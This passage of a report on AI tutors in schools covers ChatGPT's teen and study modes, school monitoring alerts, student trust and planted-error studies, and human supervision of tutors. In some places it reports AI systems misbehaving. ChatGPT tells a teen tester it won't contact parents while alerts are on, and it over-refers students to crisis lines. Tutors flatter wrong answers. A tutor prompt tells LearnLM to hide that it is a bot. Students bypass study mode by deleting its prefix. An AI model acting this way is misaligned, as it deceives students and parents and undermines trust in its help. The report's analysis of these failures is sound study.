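| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of replies with any of the three resources barely changed, although the fall in hotline referrals has received the most attention. Hotline referrals fell from 63 to 3 percent on depression but rose from 4 to 58 percent on substance use. The most worrying result is probably the fall in hotline referrals from 88 to 77 percent on suicide and self-harm, where a hotline is plainly appropriate. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that needed none, and students who see such referrals too often may stop reading them.

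Before the launch, nearly every reply to a serious prompt contained a question, often about whether the student was safe right now. Afterwards, 13 percent did. The later replies were about half as long but harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade one. In one conversation, a tester described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult.

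Other protections worked. ChatGPT refused all romantic and sexual roleplay, and it generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. When a tester posed as a 13-year-old with an eating disorder, ChatGPT recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a pediatrician. The clinicians who reviewed the replies found much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before the launch.

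Common Sense Media acknowledges two limits of its before-and-after comparison. The testers did not measure how far their raters agreed with one another. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen version may not have caused the differences, though teenagers using the product in September got the same replies whatever the cause.

### How students left study mode

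The same evaluation tested study mode, ChatGPT's tutoring setting. A parent can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in this mode. The software does this by putting "@study" in front of each message. After a tester deleted that prefix, ChatGPT completed every assignment.

Students could also often get answers without leaving study mode. When a tester asked for a finished assignment, a pop-up offered the option "Show me the answer" in 43 percent of replies to a 13-year-old's account with Study Hours on and in 90 percent of replies to a 17-year-old's account using the prefix. With study mode off, ChatGPT suggested using it in 91 percent of runs but still completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, it had completed about 80 percent.

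ChatGPT usually gave the answer after one click, whereas the persistent students in the answer-leakage experiments had to press a tutor for it over several turns. OpenAI told Education Week that it designed study mode to give students agency, and the testers found that the mode usually guided students who chose not to see the answer. But unlike Kestin's physics tutor, ChatGPT offered the answer before students had tried the problem. A parent who sets Study Hours is therefore choosing a default that the student can ignore, and OpenAI says the feature doesn't block access to ordinary ChatGPT.

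### What school monitoring software has caught

Schools used automated alerts for years before they had LLM tutors. Gaggle, one of the largest American suppliers, scans what students write in school accounts. About 1,500 districts with some six million students use it, according to ABC News' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, but investigation finds risks*. In Marketplace's *Schools are using AI tracking software on student devices, recent investigation shows*, a reporter explains that a company employee reviews worrying messages and contacts the school, which decides whether to speak to the student or family. If nobody answers in a severe case, the company may call the police.

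Suppliers rarely publish how often their alerts are wrong. The best figures come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained the district's records. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Its officials also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In Vancouver, Washington, alerts often helped counselors reach students who might otherwise have struggled in silence.

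Nobody knows how many crises the software missed in these districts. Even a large number of alerts doesn't show that, or how many of the alerts were right. MMGuardian, a monitoring app for parents, has flagged over 1.5 million cases of possible imminent suicide risk, but *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* notes that its alerts haven't been independently validated.

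Wrong alerts have done serious harm. In Tennessee, Gaggle's software flagged a 13-year-old's offensive joke to friends who had been teasing her, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. But state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately, so the law had set a harsh response before any software was involved.

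Even a correct alert can lead to a harmful response. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for psychiatric evaluation. Some of the hospitalisations may have saved lives, but the figures don't show how many were necessary. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such evaluations as traumatic.

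People can also fail to notice that an alert has been cancelled. At a Baltimore County high school in 2025, a system that looks for guns in camera footage flagged a bag of crisps. Staff cancelled the alert within minutes, but the principal missed the cancellation and asked for police involvement, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*. Officers arrived and handcuffed students. Corrections to distress alerts likewise need to reach everyone who received the original warning.

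### Ninety real alerts and 999 false ones

Because real crises are rare, even a classifier that seldom flags ordinary conversations can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations involve a crisis, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It flags 90 real crises and 999 other conversations, so only about 8 percent of its alerts are correct.

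Human review can improve this a lot. If reviewers correctly pass on 90 percent of the real cases and 5 percent of the false ones, the result is:

| | Real crises | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | 999 |
| Passed on by reviewers | 81 | 50 |

Now about 62 percent of the alerts are right, but the system as a whole misses 19 crises instead of 10. At three minutes per case, the reviewers need about 54 hours. A higher classifier threshold would save much of that time but miss more students. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations and caught 60 percent of crises, reviewers would have only 160 cases to read, but the classifier would miss 40 students in crisis.

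The invented rate of 100 in 100,000 is close to a published one. KNKX's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, or 150 cases in 100,000, about 12 percent of the same classifier's alerts would be correct. But OpenAI's figure covers users of all ages, and the rate among students using a mathematics tutor could be much lower.

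Roughly a third of Lawrence's alerts were worth attention, a higher share than the classifier alone achieves in this example. Gaggle's employees had already reviewed some of the cases, and the district probably counted problems far less serious than a life-threatening crisis as genuine.

False alarms also burden a counselor more than a parent. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepts some of them on the grounds that alerting a parent is better than staying silent, which is reasonable if a parent gets one mistaken message in several years. A counselor, however, receives the false alarms for every student. Phillips supports around 360 middle schoolers. If each had 200 conversations a year and the software wrongly flagged 1 percent, she would get four false alerts every school day. Yeo's *LLM Safety in an Educational Context* reports that teachers in Singapore wanted a monitoring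 system for their national learning platform to put accuracy before speed, partly because false alarms would make them lose confidence in it. They also wanted to see the whole conversation, since some students invent shocking stories to amuse themselves.

### Whether students will still speak

Alerts work only if students write honestly, and some do so because they think no adult will read their messages. KNKX reported that Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided in ChatGPT for months before her suicide, while her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how serious her condition was. A chat log may therefore contain the only warning, but someone in her position might have written nothing if she had expected an alert.

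There is little evidence on how many students stay silent about a crisis because they are monitored. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites research in which most parents, teachers and administrators supported monitoring for risks of harm, while students' attitudes were mixed. Even if alerts deterred half of the students who would have disclosed a crisis, they could bring help to many of the others. But the deterred students would also miss the hotline number and the advice to tell someone, and they might use their own phones to confide in a chatbot that alerts nobody.

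Telling students honestly when an adult will be alerted should limit the damage to their trust. Phillips tells students that their chats are confidential until they can't be. When a tester posed as a 16-year-old on an account with parental alerts switched on, ChatGPT said it wouldn't contact parents. A student who believed that and then saw a parent receive an alert would have good reason not to confide in a chatbot again, or perhaps in the parent.

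How much an alert reveals also matters. OpenAI sends parents a short description of the concern and no transcript. Including a time would make the alert more useful and barely reduce privacy. Keeping more information is risky, as when Vancouver's schools accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, some about depression and abuse. The software has also revealed LGBTQ+ students' identities to adults they had not chosen to tell.

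For some students, a parent is the wrong person to alert. One teenager invented by the testers lived with an abusive father and feared what he would do if he found out. OpenAI's system can notify only the linked parent. A school product can alert the safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection, who may know the family and can decide whether calling home is safe. But many of these messages arrive in the evening or during the holidays, so the school also has to decide who will answer when that person is off duty.

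## When students trust an AI tutor too much or too little

Students judge how far they can trust a chatbot when they decide whether to confide in it. They make a smaller judgement of the same kind whenever an AI tutor explains a step of algebra. If the tutor wrongly says that X = 24 solves X + 4 = 20, the student is usually the only person who can object.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews how people work with autopilots, navigation systems and other machinery. It defines trust as an attitude in which a person expects something or someone to help them reach a goal, although the outcome is uncertain and they could end up worse off. Reliance is behaviour, such as copying down the tutor's next step, and reliability is how often the tutor is right.

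A student may rely on a tutor without trusting it, perhaps because the homework is due in ten minutes, or trust it without using it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust led the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty to let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, losing much of the benefit the machines could have brought.

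For a single reply from an AI tutor, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Student accepts the reply | Student rejects the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor is right | The student uses correct help | Under-reliance: the student loses correct help |
| Tutor is wrong | Over-reliance: the student absorbs the mistake | The student catches the mistake and can report it |

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) scored people in this way on AI-written plans and drafts. Participants generally judged work with planted errors less accurately than work without any.

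Students need to know which of a tutor's replies to doubt, as well as how often the tutor is wrong. Suppose a tutor is right in 95 of 100 replies. A student who accepts them all accepts five mistakes. A student who rejects five at random has matched the tutor's average reliability, but on average catches only 0.25 mistakes and rejects 4.75 correct replies. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for trust that attaches to a particular function of the machine, or to the machine at a particular moment. A student might reasonably trust a tutor on linear equations but check everything it says about its sources.

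Operators depend on students' judgement because a student who catches a mistake can tell the teacher or press a report button, and the supplier learns of a fault that its tests missed. If the student accepts the mistake, the log looks like a successful lesson. Human teachers often learn of their mistakes from the class, as the assessment company No More Marking points out, but only one student can notice a mistake in a private conversation with an AI tutor.

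Factual errors by AI tutors may be rare. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found 5 factual errors in 3,617 drafts by Google's LearnLM, or about 0.14 percent. No More Marking calculates that, at that rate, a student who exchanged 50 messages with a chatbot in every mathematics lesson would encounter about 12 errors a year.

### What happened when researchers planted errors

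Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built an introductory statistics chatbot that was programmed to make specific factual errors, to see how many of the errors learners would notice (*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*). The 177 college students and adult learners also had an online textbook and search engines, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Every reply had a report button, and learners earned a small bonus for reporting a problem. They still had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent in a group whose chatbot made none.

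Some participants may have noticed errors without reporting them. The study was also quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the errors they encountered, and practice scores are not exam scores. But the gap is large, and the participants had more reason to look for mistakes than most students doing homework.

At a 15 percent reporting rate, a student would report about two of those 12 errors a year. If ten students saw the same wrong sentence and each decided independently whether to report it, the chance of at least one report would be 80 percent (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Having many students helps less with an LLM tutor, which may make a particular mistake only once.

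Beginners had the most trouble. Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which is little use to someone who knows nothing about the topic or has learned it wrongly. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. People who trusted it less were more likely to report its errors correctly. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell furthest among women and people with little prior knowledge.

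*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 252 learners worked on twelve mathematics problems. Three groups got feedback in which none, half or all of the messages contained errors, and a fourth got no feedback. Surprisingly, learners whose messages all contained errors improved more than those who got no feedback. They were also more confused and took longer, and Steinbach and colleagues suggest that they noticed the errors and thought harder. The group with errors in half its messages showed no significant gain.

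People probably soon stop believing a tutor that is always wrong, whereas one that is right half the time leaves them unsure whether to believe it. A tutor that makes one factual error in about 700 replies differs from both because it gives students little reason to keep checking, so they may well miss a larger share of its errors. The trial also used the same questions before and after the feedback, so its gains are weak evidence of lasting understanding.

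In this trial, as in Li's study, prior knowledge helped people recognise wrong feedback. But it did not change how much they learned in this trial, while beginners in Li's study lost more than the others. The evidence that beginners miss errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that they always learn less because of them.

Whether students notice an error also depends on what kind it is. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, a 2025 paper on feedback for statistics exams, describes a question about owning dogs or cats for which the model's feedback invented birds and fishes. Most students would notice that, though they are much less likely to notice a fluent but wrong explanation of a statistical concept. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), the errors students mentioned most often were faulty citations and made-up information, both of which they can look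 up. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) cites a case in which children accepted ChatGPT's wrong answer to a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical. A supplier that ranked faults by the number of student complaints would therefore fix the easily noticed errors first.

### Children, robots and wrong answers

An experiment with robots seems to show that children defer to machines more than adults do. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) adapted a test by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Participants said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after three small humanoid robots had answered. In 12 of 18 rounds, the robots all gave the same wrong answer.

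Sixty adults took the test alone, with the robots, or with three people told to give wrong answers. The human group lowered the adults' accuracy, but the robots did not. Then 43 children aged 7 to 9 took the test alone or with the robots. The University of Plymouth reports that the children scored 87 percent alone and 75 percent with the robots. When the robots were wrong, 74 percent of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answer.

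Each round had only two wrong lines, so random mistakes would have matched the robots' answer about half the time. The robots influenced the children, but most of their answers were still right. The experiment had no group of child actors, so it can't show whether robots influence children more than classmates do. Vollmer and colleagues also acknowledge that the children may have been deferring to the adult who ran the session.

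The robot study's setting was also quite different from tutoring. The children could see the correct line but had to contradict a group in public to say so, whereas a student using an AI tutor usually faces no group and often doesn't know the answer. The study is therefore good evidence about social pressure from machines but much weaker evidence about whether children believe an AI tutor's explanation.

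Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, tested trust in a setting closer to a lesson. In an online game, 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults guessed the names of unfamiliar objects after hearing a robot or human partner's guess. The partner was right four times and then wrong four times. The older children trusted the partner less than the younger children and adults did, and became still more sceptical after its errors. But these older children kept trusting a robot for longer if it apologised, while an apology from a human had no such effect. LLM tutors apologise readily, but an apology does not make their next answer more likely to be right.

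Even younger children consider how accurate a machine has been. Stower, Kappas and Sommer found that 111 children aged 3 to 6 preferred to learn new words from whichever speaker, human or robot, had named familiar objects correctly. When both had been right, the children favoured the robot. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, Li and Yow (2024) studied 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 and found that the younger ones trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot, while the older ones did not.

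These children could see the mistakes, either because they knew the objects or because the game showed them who was right. A student learning quadratic equations for the first time has no such evidence.

Evidence on older students' trust in LLM chatbots is thinner. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 students aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots. Students aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident than those aged 14 to 18 did, but the groups had only 24 and 15 students, so this difference is tentative. Some younger students deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do. Older students associated trustworthiness with openness about limits. Ozturk and colleagues also cite research in which older children were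 less inclined to treat machines as human but more inclined to trust information from them. Overtrust may therefore not disappear as students grow up.

### What makes a tutor seem reliable

The chatbot builder in that study had a slider that changed only how confident the chatbot sounded. At the lowest setting, the chatbot began answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", and at the highest with "The answer is". Students therefore saw a separate bar showing the model's confidence in each answer. Most people who use an LLM tutor get the confident wording without the bar. Li told Stevens News that chatbots' eloquence and confidence make them seem competent, which leads people to trust them.

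Giving a machine a name and a face can also encourage people to treat it as a person. Vollmer and colleagues gave their robots names, individual voices and different eye colours for this reason. They also describe an older experiment in which people rated a computer more favourably when it asked for the rating itself than when another computer asked. A supplier that has its tutor ask "Was this helpful?" may therefore get flattering answers. Students' impressions of their own learning are also a poor guide. KQED reports that in the Turkish trial of two AI tutors, students did not think ChatGPT had caused them to learn less, even though it had.

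The evidence that human-like design makes students believe wrong answers is mixed. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) found that computer science students rated their tutor's feedback about equally reliable whether they believed the tutor was a human or an AI. But in *The Minds That Matter*, children aged about seven and a half and older preferred to get facts from a robot described as having a mind rather than one described as having a heart. Rules against human-like design may therefore do more to prevent emotional attachment than to protect students from factual errors.

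Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of the truth, is a more direct threat to accuracy. A sycophantic tutor might call a wrong answer good because the student seems proud of it. *The Yes-Bot Problem* (2025) describes a test of five LLMs in which simulated students asked for help checking their work. The models' accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by as much when the student mentioned the right one. Such a tutor is therefore less reliable for students who are mistaken and need more help.

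Sycophancy probably comes partly from the same training on people's ratings that encourages models to give answers away. A new version of a model can be more sycophantic than the last, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it was too flattering.

Asking "Are you sure?" is the simplest way for a student to check a reply, but it doesn't help if the tutor backs down whether it was right or wrong. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* concludes that students can't tell a real correction from mere agreement. A supplier can test for this by having simulated students challenge equal numbers of correct and incorrect replies. A good tutor should back down far more often when it was wrong.

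### Ignored help and gamed hints

A student who catches an AI tutor in one mistake may then dismiss much of its correct help. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* cites research from 2003 in which people quickly lost trust in an automated decision aid after seeing it err. The same research found that explaining why errors occurred increased both trust and reliance. Such explanations could keep students from rejecting a useful tutor, but they might also restore trust that the tutor doesn't deserve.

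Other students trust the help completely and use it to avoid the work. In Cognitive Tutor, a student could click through the first two hints without reading them to reach the third, which gave the answer to the step. Ryan Baker and colleagues, who observed Cognitive Tutor classes in the early 2000s, called this kind of behaviour "gaming the system" and found that students who often did it learned less than their classmates. Gaming may not have caused the whole difference, because students who already don't understand the material have more reason to do it.

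Lee and See's definition of trust helps explain why better calibration wouldn't stop such students. They define trust in relation to the person's own goal, so a student who wants to finish by eight o'clock is right to trust a hint that gives away the step. With an LLM tutor, the student can do much the same by asking until it gives the answer.

Trusting an AI tutor too much or too little makes usage logs misleading. A student who accepts every hint and completes every problem may be learning well, believing the tutor's errors or copying its answers. The operator can tell these cases apart only by checking later what the student can do without the tutor.

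### What the remedies achieve

A remedy for overtrust should make students reject more wrong replies without rejecting many more correct ones, which gets harder as tutors improve. Suppose a tutor gets 990 of 1,000 replies right, and a warning lowers students' acceptance of wrong replies from 85 to 60 percent and of correct replies from 95 to 85 percent. Students then accept two or three fewer wrong replies but reject 99 more correct ones. The warning may still be worthwhile if students who doubt a reply check the textbook, but not if they give up.

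*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test of how learners respond when a chatbot states its uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer wrong replies when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that learners need more credible signals, and that designers have to keep learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot. A chatbot that always expresses doubt doesn't help learners tell wrong replies from correct ones, so some may also have rejected good help. A tutor that expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong would be more useful, provided it could estimate that likelihood accurately.

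The same study also tested shorter replies, which helped learners detect errors involving faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other resources more often. Shortening replies is an attractive remedy because it makes each reply easier to check instead of asking students to distrust all of them.

A general warning that the tutor can make mistakes is even easier to add. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) tested one with 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*. The students practised equations with a fox character called Maddox. Some saw a message saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically, while the others saw only a request to read his messages carefully. Maddox's hints were rule-based and contained no errors.

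The warned students asked for 1.09 hints per step on average, compared with 0.75 for the others. Their error rate and time per step did not differ significantly. The warning didn't discourage students from asking for correct hints, but the experiment can't show whether it would have helped them catch a wrong one. The extra requests could reflect careful checking, anxiety or gaming the tutor. The difference in hint requests is statistically fragile (p = 0.02, with three outcomes tested). The study has no results on learning because cancelled classes kept many students from taking the final test.

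Showing sources should help most with errors that students can look up. But Li's 2025 participants could use a textbook and search engines and still reported few errors, so access to sources isn't enough if students see no reason to open them. LLM tutors can also invent citations, as Pisan's tutor did.

A teacher could instead plan the errors. Nagashima and colleagues cite research in which students who studied and corrected wrong solutions understood the material more deeply than those who studied only correct ones. Telling students in advance that one of the tutor's replies contains a mistake, and going through the mistake with them before the lesson ends, would be safest. Since most learners in Li's study missed the errors, an unannounced mistake that nobody corrected would teach many students something false.

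Ozturk and colleagues cite work in which children who trained their own models became more sceptical of what devices can do. That doesn't show the children learned when to trust a tutor, because a child who rejects every reply would also count as more sceptical. A school could test whether a lesson about AI teaches this by giving students a mix of right and wrong replies before and after the lesson, and counting the wrong replies they accept and the right ones they reject.

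Li suggests that instructors consider withholding chatbots from students who are new to a concept until they know the basics. This fits the evidence that prior knowledge helps people spot errors, although Li offers it as a suggestion, not a tested remedy. It would also leave students without the tutor when they most need an explanation, so a teacher would have to be available to give one.

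## What a teacher can supervise while students use AI tutors

Most learners in the planted-error experiments did not report the mistakes, so someone who knows the subject has to look for them too. In a school, that is usually a teacher who is also running a lesson for 30 students. The teacher's options for dealing with a bad message from the tutor depend on whether they see it before the student does, shortly afterwards, or after the lesson.

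### Before, during or after the conversation

Suppose an AI tutor wrongly tells a student that X = 24 is correct for X + 4 = 20. If an adult has to approve each message, the adult can correct the error before the student sees it. A teacher who is watching live may spot it a minute later and walk over before the student solves more equations the same way. A teacher who reads the log that evening can only reteach the step the next day.

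| Arrangement | Can prevent | Can only discover |
|---|---|---|
| An adult approves each message | Any fault the adult recognises | Faults the adult approved by mistake, if somebody rereads the log |
| An adult watches live and steps in | Further harm in the same conversation | The message that made the adult step in |
| An adult reads logs or summaries afterwards | A repeat in later lessons | Everything that went wrong in that session |

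The Straits Times' *AI ‘cannot replace’ relationships* describes two classrooms in Singapore that show the second and third arrangements. Kenny Ng walks around the room to see which tasks his Primary 3 pupils struggle with as they practise Chinese on the Education Ministry's platform. Charles Yip's Secondary 2 students get instant feedback on their mathematics from a commercial tool called Snorkl, which stores their work and scores for him to review.

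Yip also does much of his supervising before the lesson. He spends several hours entering wrong answers that students might give and checking that the AI responds with useful feedback instead of the solution. Like Cognitive Tutor's rules for common mistakes, these checks cover only mistakes that someone anticipated.

One of Yip's students, a shy 14-year-old, says she no longer needs to approach teachers for help because the AI tools can give it. That is good for her as long as the help is correct. But teachers also learn from a student's question that something is unclear, and Yip now has to find that out from the stored work.

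### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

The best test of message-by-message approval is a randomised trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics platform that hundreds of UK secondary schools use. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports the trial, which ran from 13 May to 30 June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools.

When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform either showed a hint that Eedi had written in advance (91 students) or opened a chat session (74 students). The software randomly assigned each chat session to a human tutor working alone or a human tutor supervising LearnLM. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, worked in both kinds of session. In supervised sessions, LearnLM drafted each message from a prompt that included the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception.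 The tutor then approved the draft, or edited or replaced it until they would have been happy to send it as their own.

Tutors approved 74.4 percent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. They edited only one or two characters in another 2 percent, nearly always to remove or change an emoji. About 44 percent of all edits changed the pace, typically to let a student move on after finding the answer. Another third made the facts or the context clearer, and a fifth adjusted the tone.

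A later review found no harmful content and five factual errors. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, which the tutor changed to 3, and another contained a word in Chinese characters. The other three misstated details such as which answer the student had chosen.

The table gives success rates after adjustment for students' earlier performance.

| | Written hint | Human tutor alone | Supervised LearnLM |
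|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Students did about equally well on the original problem with either kind of tutoring. On new problems, students tutored by supervised LearnLM scored 5.5 points higher than those taught by human tutors alone, but the 95 percent interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the human tutors may have done just as well or slightly better. Students also attempted the new problem on the same day, so the result is weak evidence of what they would remember a month later.

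The researchers counted a chat as a hint if the student cancelled it before the first message arrived, which weakens the comparison with hints because students who cancel may differ from those who stay. Google and Eedi also have a commercial interest in the result, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

### What approval says about LearnLM on its own

The trial is good evidence that trained tutors can work with LearnLM, but much weaker evidence about what students would receive without a tutor, because no student in the trial used it that way.

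The count of five errors is a minimum, because the reviewers checked only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. They would have missed any wrong statement in a draft that a tutor had approved unchanged.

Each correction also improved the conversation that LearnLM's next draft built on. Without a supervisor, LearnLM would have continued from its own mistake or had to respond to a student who was by then annoyed. The approval rate is therefore probably higher than the share of acceptable messages in a conversation that nobody corrects.

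A typical session had about eight drafts, and tutors changed about two of them. Even at this measured rate, only about 9 percent of sessions would need no edits if edits fell independently (0.744⁸). Edits probably cluster in difficult sessions, so the true share is likely to be higher. Most edits were about patience or tone, and answering one question too many does a student no great harm. But the tutors said some students became so frustrated that they lost all interest in the problem.

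Without a supervisor, LearnLM would also be lying to children if it followed the same prompt. The prompt instructed it to hide that it was a bot, and supplied a line reminding rude students that they were speaking to a real person. With supervision, that line was at least partly true, because a teacher approved every message and students knew from the consent process that their tutors might use AI.

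A follow-up trial could settle much of this by adding sessions in which LearnLM sends messages without a supervisor, on topics where it has made few mistakes. Experts could then read the conversations from both groups without knowing which sessions were supervised.

### What approval costs

After the trial, the researchers ran an informal simulation in which six tutors played students and six others taught them. New sessions began every minute until the tutor asked for help or left a student waiting for more than a minute. Tutors could manage 2.3 conversations at once when working alone and 3.5 when supervising LearnLM. The supervised sessions lasted longer, so the number of sessions per hour rose less, from about 35 to 41.

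At that rate, a class of 30 who all needed help at once would require nine supervisors. The arrangement is more practical when students need help only occasionally. Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reports tutors' fears that the products in England's AI tutoring programme will lack human oversight. If each of the 450,000 students the programme could reach had one short session a week, approving every message would take about 10,900 hours a week. About 310 tutors working 35-hour weeks could do that if requests were spread evenly. The service would need more tutors than that because most lessons happen in the same few hours, but it is at least conceivable on a national scale.

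Cost is more likely to be the obstacle. The researchers estimate that a supervised session costs 86 pence, less than half a penny of which is for the model. A supplier could therefore save nearly all of that by removing the person who checks the session.

### When the AI advises a human tutor

An earlier trial, *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), tested an AI that only makes suggestions to a human tutor, who writes to the student. A tutor who is unsure how to respond to a mistake presses a button. The software removes names from the conversation, sends it to a language model and shows three possible replies, each following a teaching strategy that experienced teachers use. The tutor can edit a reply, ask for another, pick a different strategy or ignore the suggestions.

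The trial ran in spring 2024 with 783 tutors from the company FEV Tutor and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 of a school district in the southern United States. Students were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson if their tutor had access to the tool. The gain was up to 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors. Tutors with access also asked probing questions more often and gave generic praise less often.

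Tutors clicked on the tool just over 2,000 times in 2,014 sessions, and some of those clicks only switched strategy, so many sessions probably included no advice. The gain may partly come from phrases that tutors learned from the tool and reused. Wang and colleagues had also planned to measure end-of-year test scores, but students moved between tutors with and without the tool, so the researchers focused on results from single lessons.

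The two systems differ most when the adult isn't paying attention. A distracted supervisor can send a bad LearnLM draft with one click, whereas a student using Tutor CoPilot gets no reply until the tutor sends one. That makes Tutor CoPilot safer, but the school still needs as many human tutors as before. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both trials. They should write better drafts, although that wouldn't necessarily make people better at checking drafts.

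### One teacher and thirty conversations

A class teacher who tries to read every message the AI tutor sends soon falls behind. If 30 students each receive one message a minute and each message takes ten seconds to read, every minute of class produces five minutes of reading. Ten seconds is realistic, since in Google and Eedi's simulation a supervisor handling 41 sessions an hour, with eight drafts each, would have about 11 seconds per draft, including edits.

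A teacher who did nothing else during a 50-minute lesson could read 20 percent of the 1,500 messages. Reading 5 percent, or 75 messages, would take a quarter of the teacher's time.

If the teacher picks messages at random, a failure that happens once has a 5 percent chance of being among them. If the same failure occurs k times, the chance of reading at least one instance is:

1 − 0.95ᵏ

| Times the failure occurs | Chance that the teacher reads at least one |
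|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 45 | 90% |

Sampling therefore works for detecting a tutor that explains negative numbers badly to everyone, but is nearly useless for detecting a single cruel reply to one student. It also can't prevent the early instances of a repeated failure. The figures hold only if the teacher recognises every failure they read. A teacher who recognises half would have only a 68 percent chance of catching at least one instance of the failure that occurs 45 times.

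What a teacher notices also depends on whether they read scattered messages or whole conversations. Suppose a tutor accepts one student's false claim and repeats it in ten messages. A teacher who reads a random 5 percent of all messages would catch the error about 40 percent of the time, while one who reads a random 5 percent of conversations in full would catch it only 5 percent of the time. But a teacher has to read the whole conversation to see that several innocent hints added up to the full solution. A teacher could read scattered messages during the lesson and one or two complete conversations afterwards.

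Software that flags suspicious messages can find failures much better than random selection, and schools already depend on such software to detect signs of distress. If the 5 percent of messages that it flags contain half of all failures, a teacher who reads them is ten times as likely to see any given failure as one who reads a random 5 percent. The teacher should still read some messages at random, because the software can't flag kinds of failure that its designers did not expect.

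Some patterns are visible only to the supplier. If a fault occurs once in each of 100 classes, about five of the teachers will read it, and each will think it is an isolated case. Unless they report it and the supplier compares the reports, nobody will learn that it is widespread.

### Dashboards

A dashboard summarizes each student's work in a few signals, so the teacher has less to read. Lumilo, an early example from Carnegie Mellon University, is a pair of mixed-reality glasses for teachers whose students are using rule-based tutors. The teacher sees a symbol above any student who appears to be stuck, idle or misusing the hints. In 2018, Holstein, McLaren and Aleven tested the glasses with 286 middle school students in 18 classes. Students learned more when their teacher had these signals than when the teacher had no glasses or glasses that showed simpler information, and the gap between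 weaker and stronger students narrowed.

Lumilo could rely on a rule-based tutor's record of which steps were right, but an LLM tutor may not have such a record. If an LLM tutor accepts the wrong answer X = 24 and then writes the teacher's summary of the lesson, the summary would probably say that the student can solve equations, and the teacher would see a green mark next to a student who needs help.

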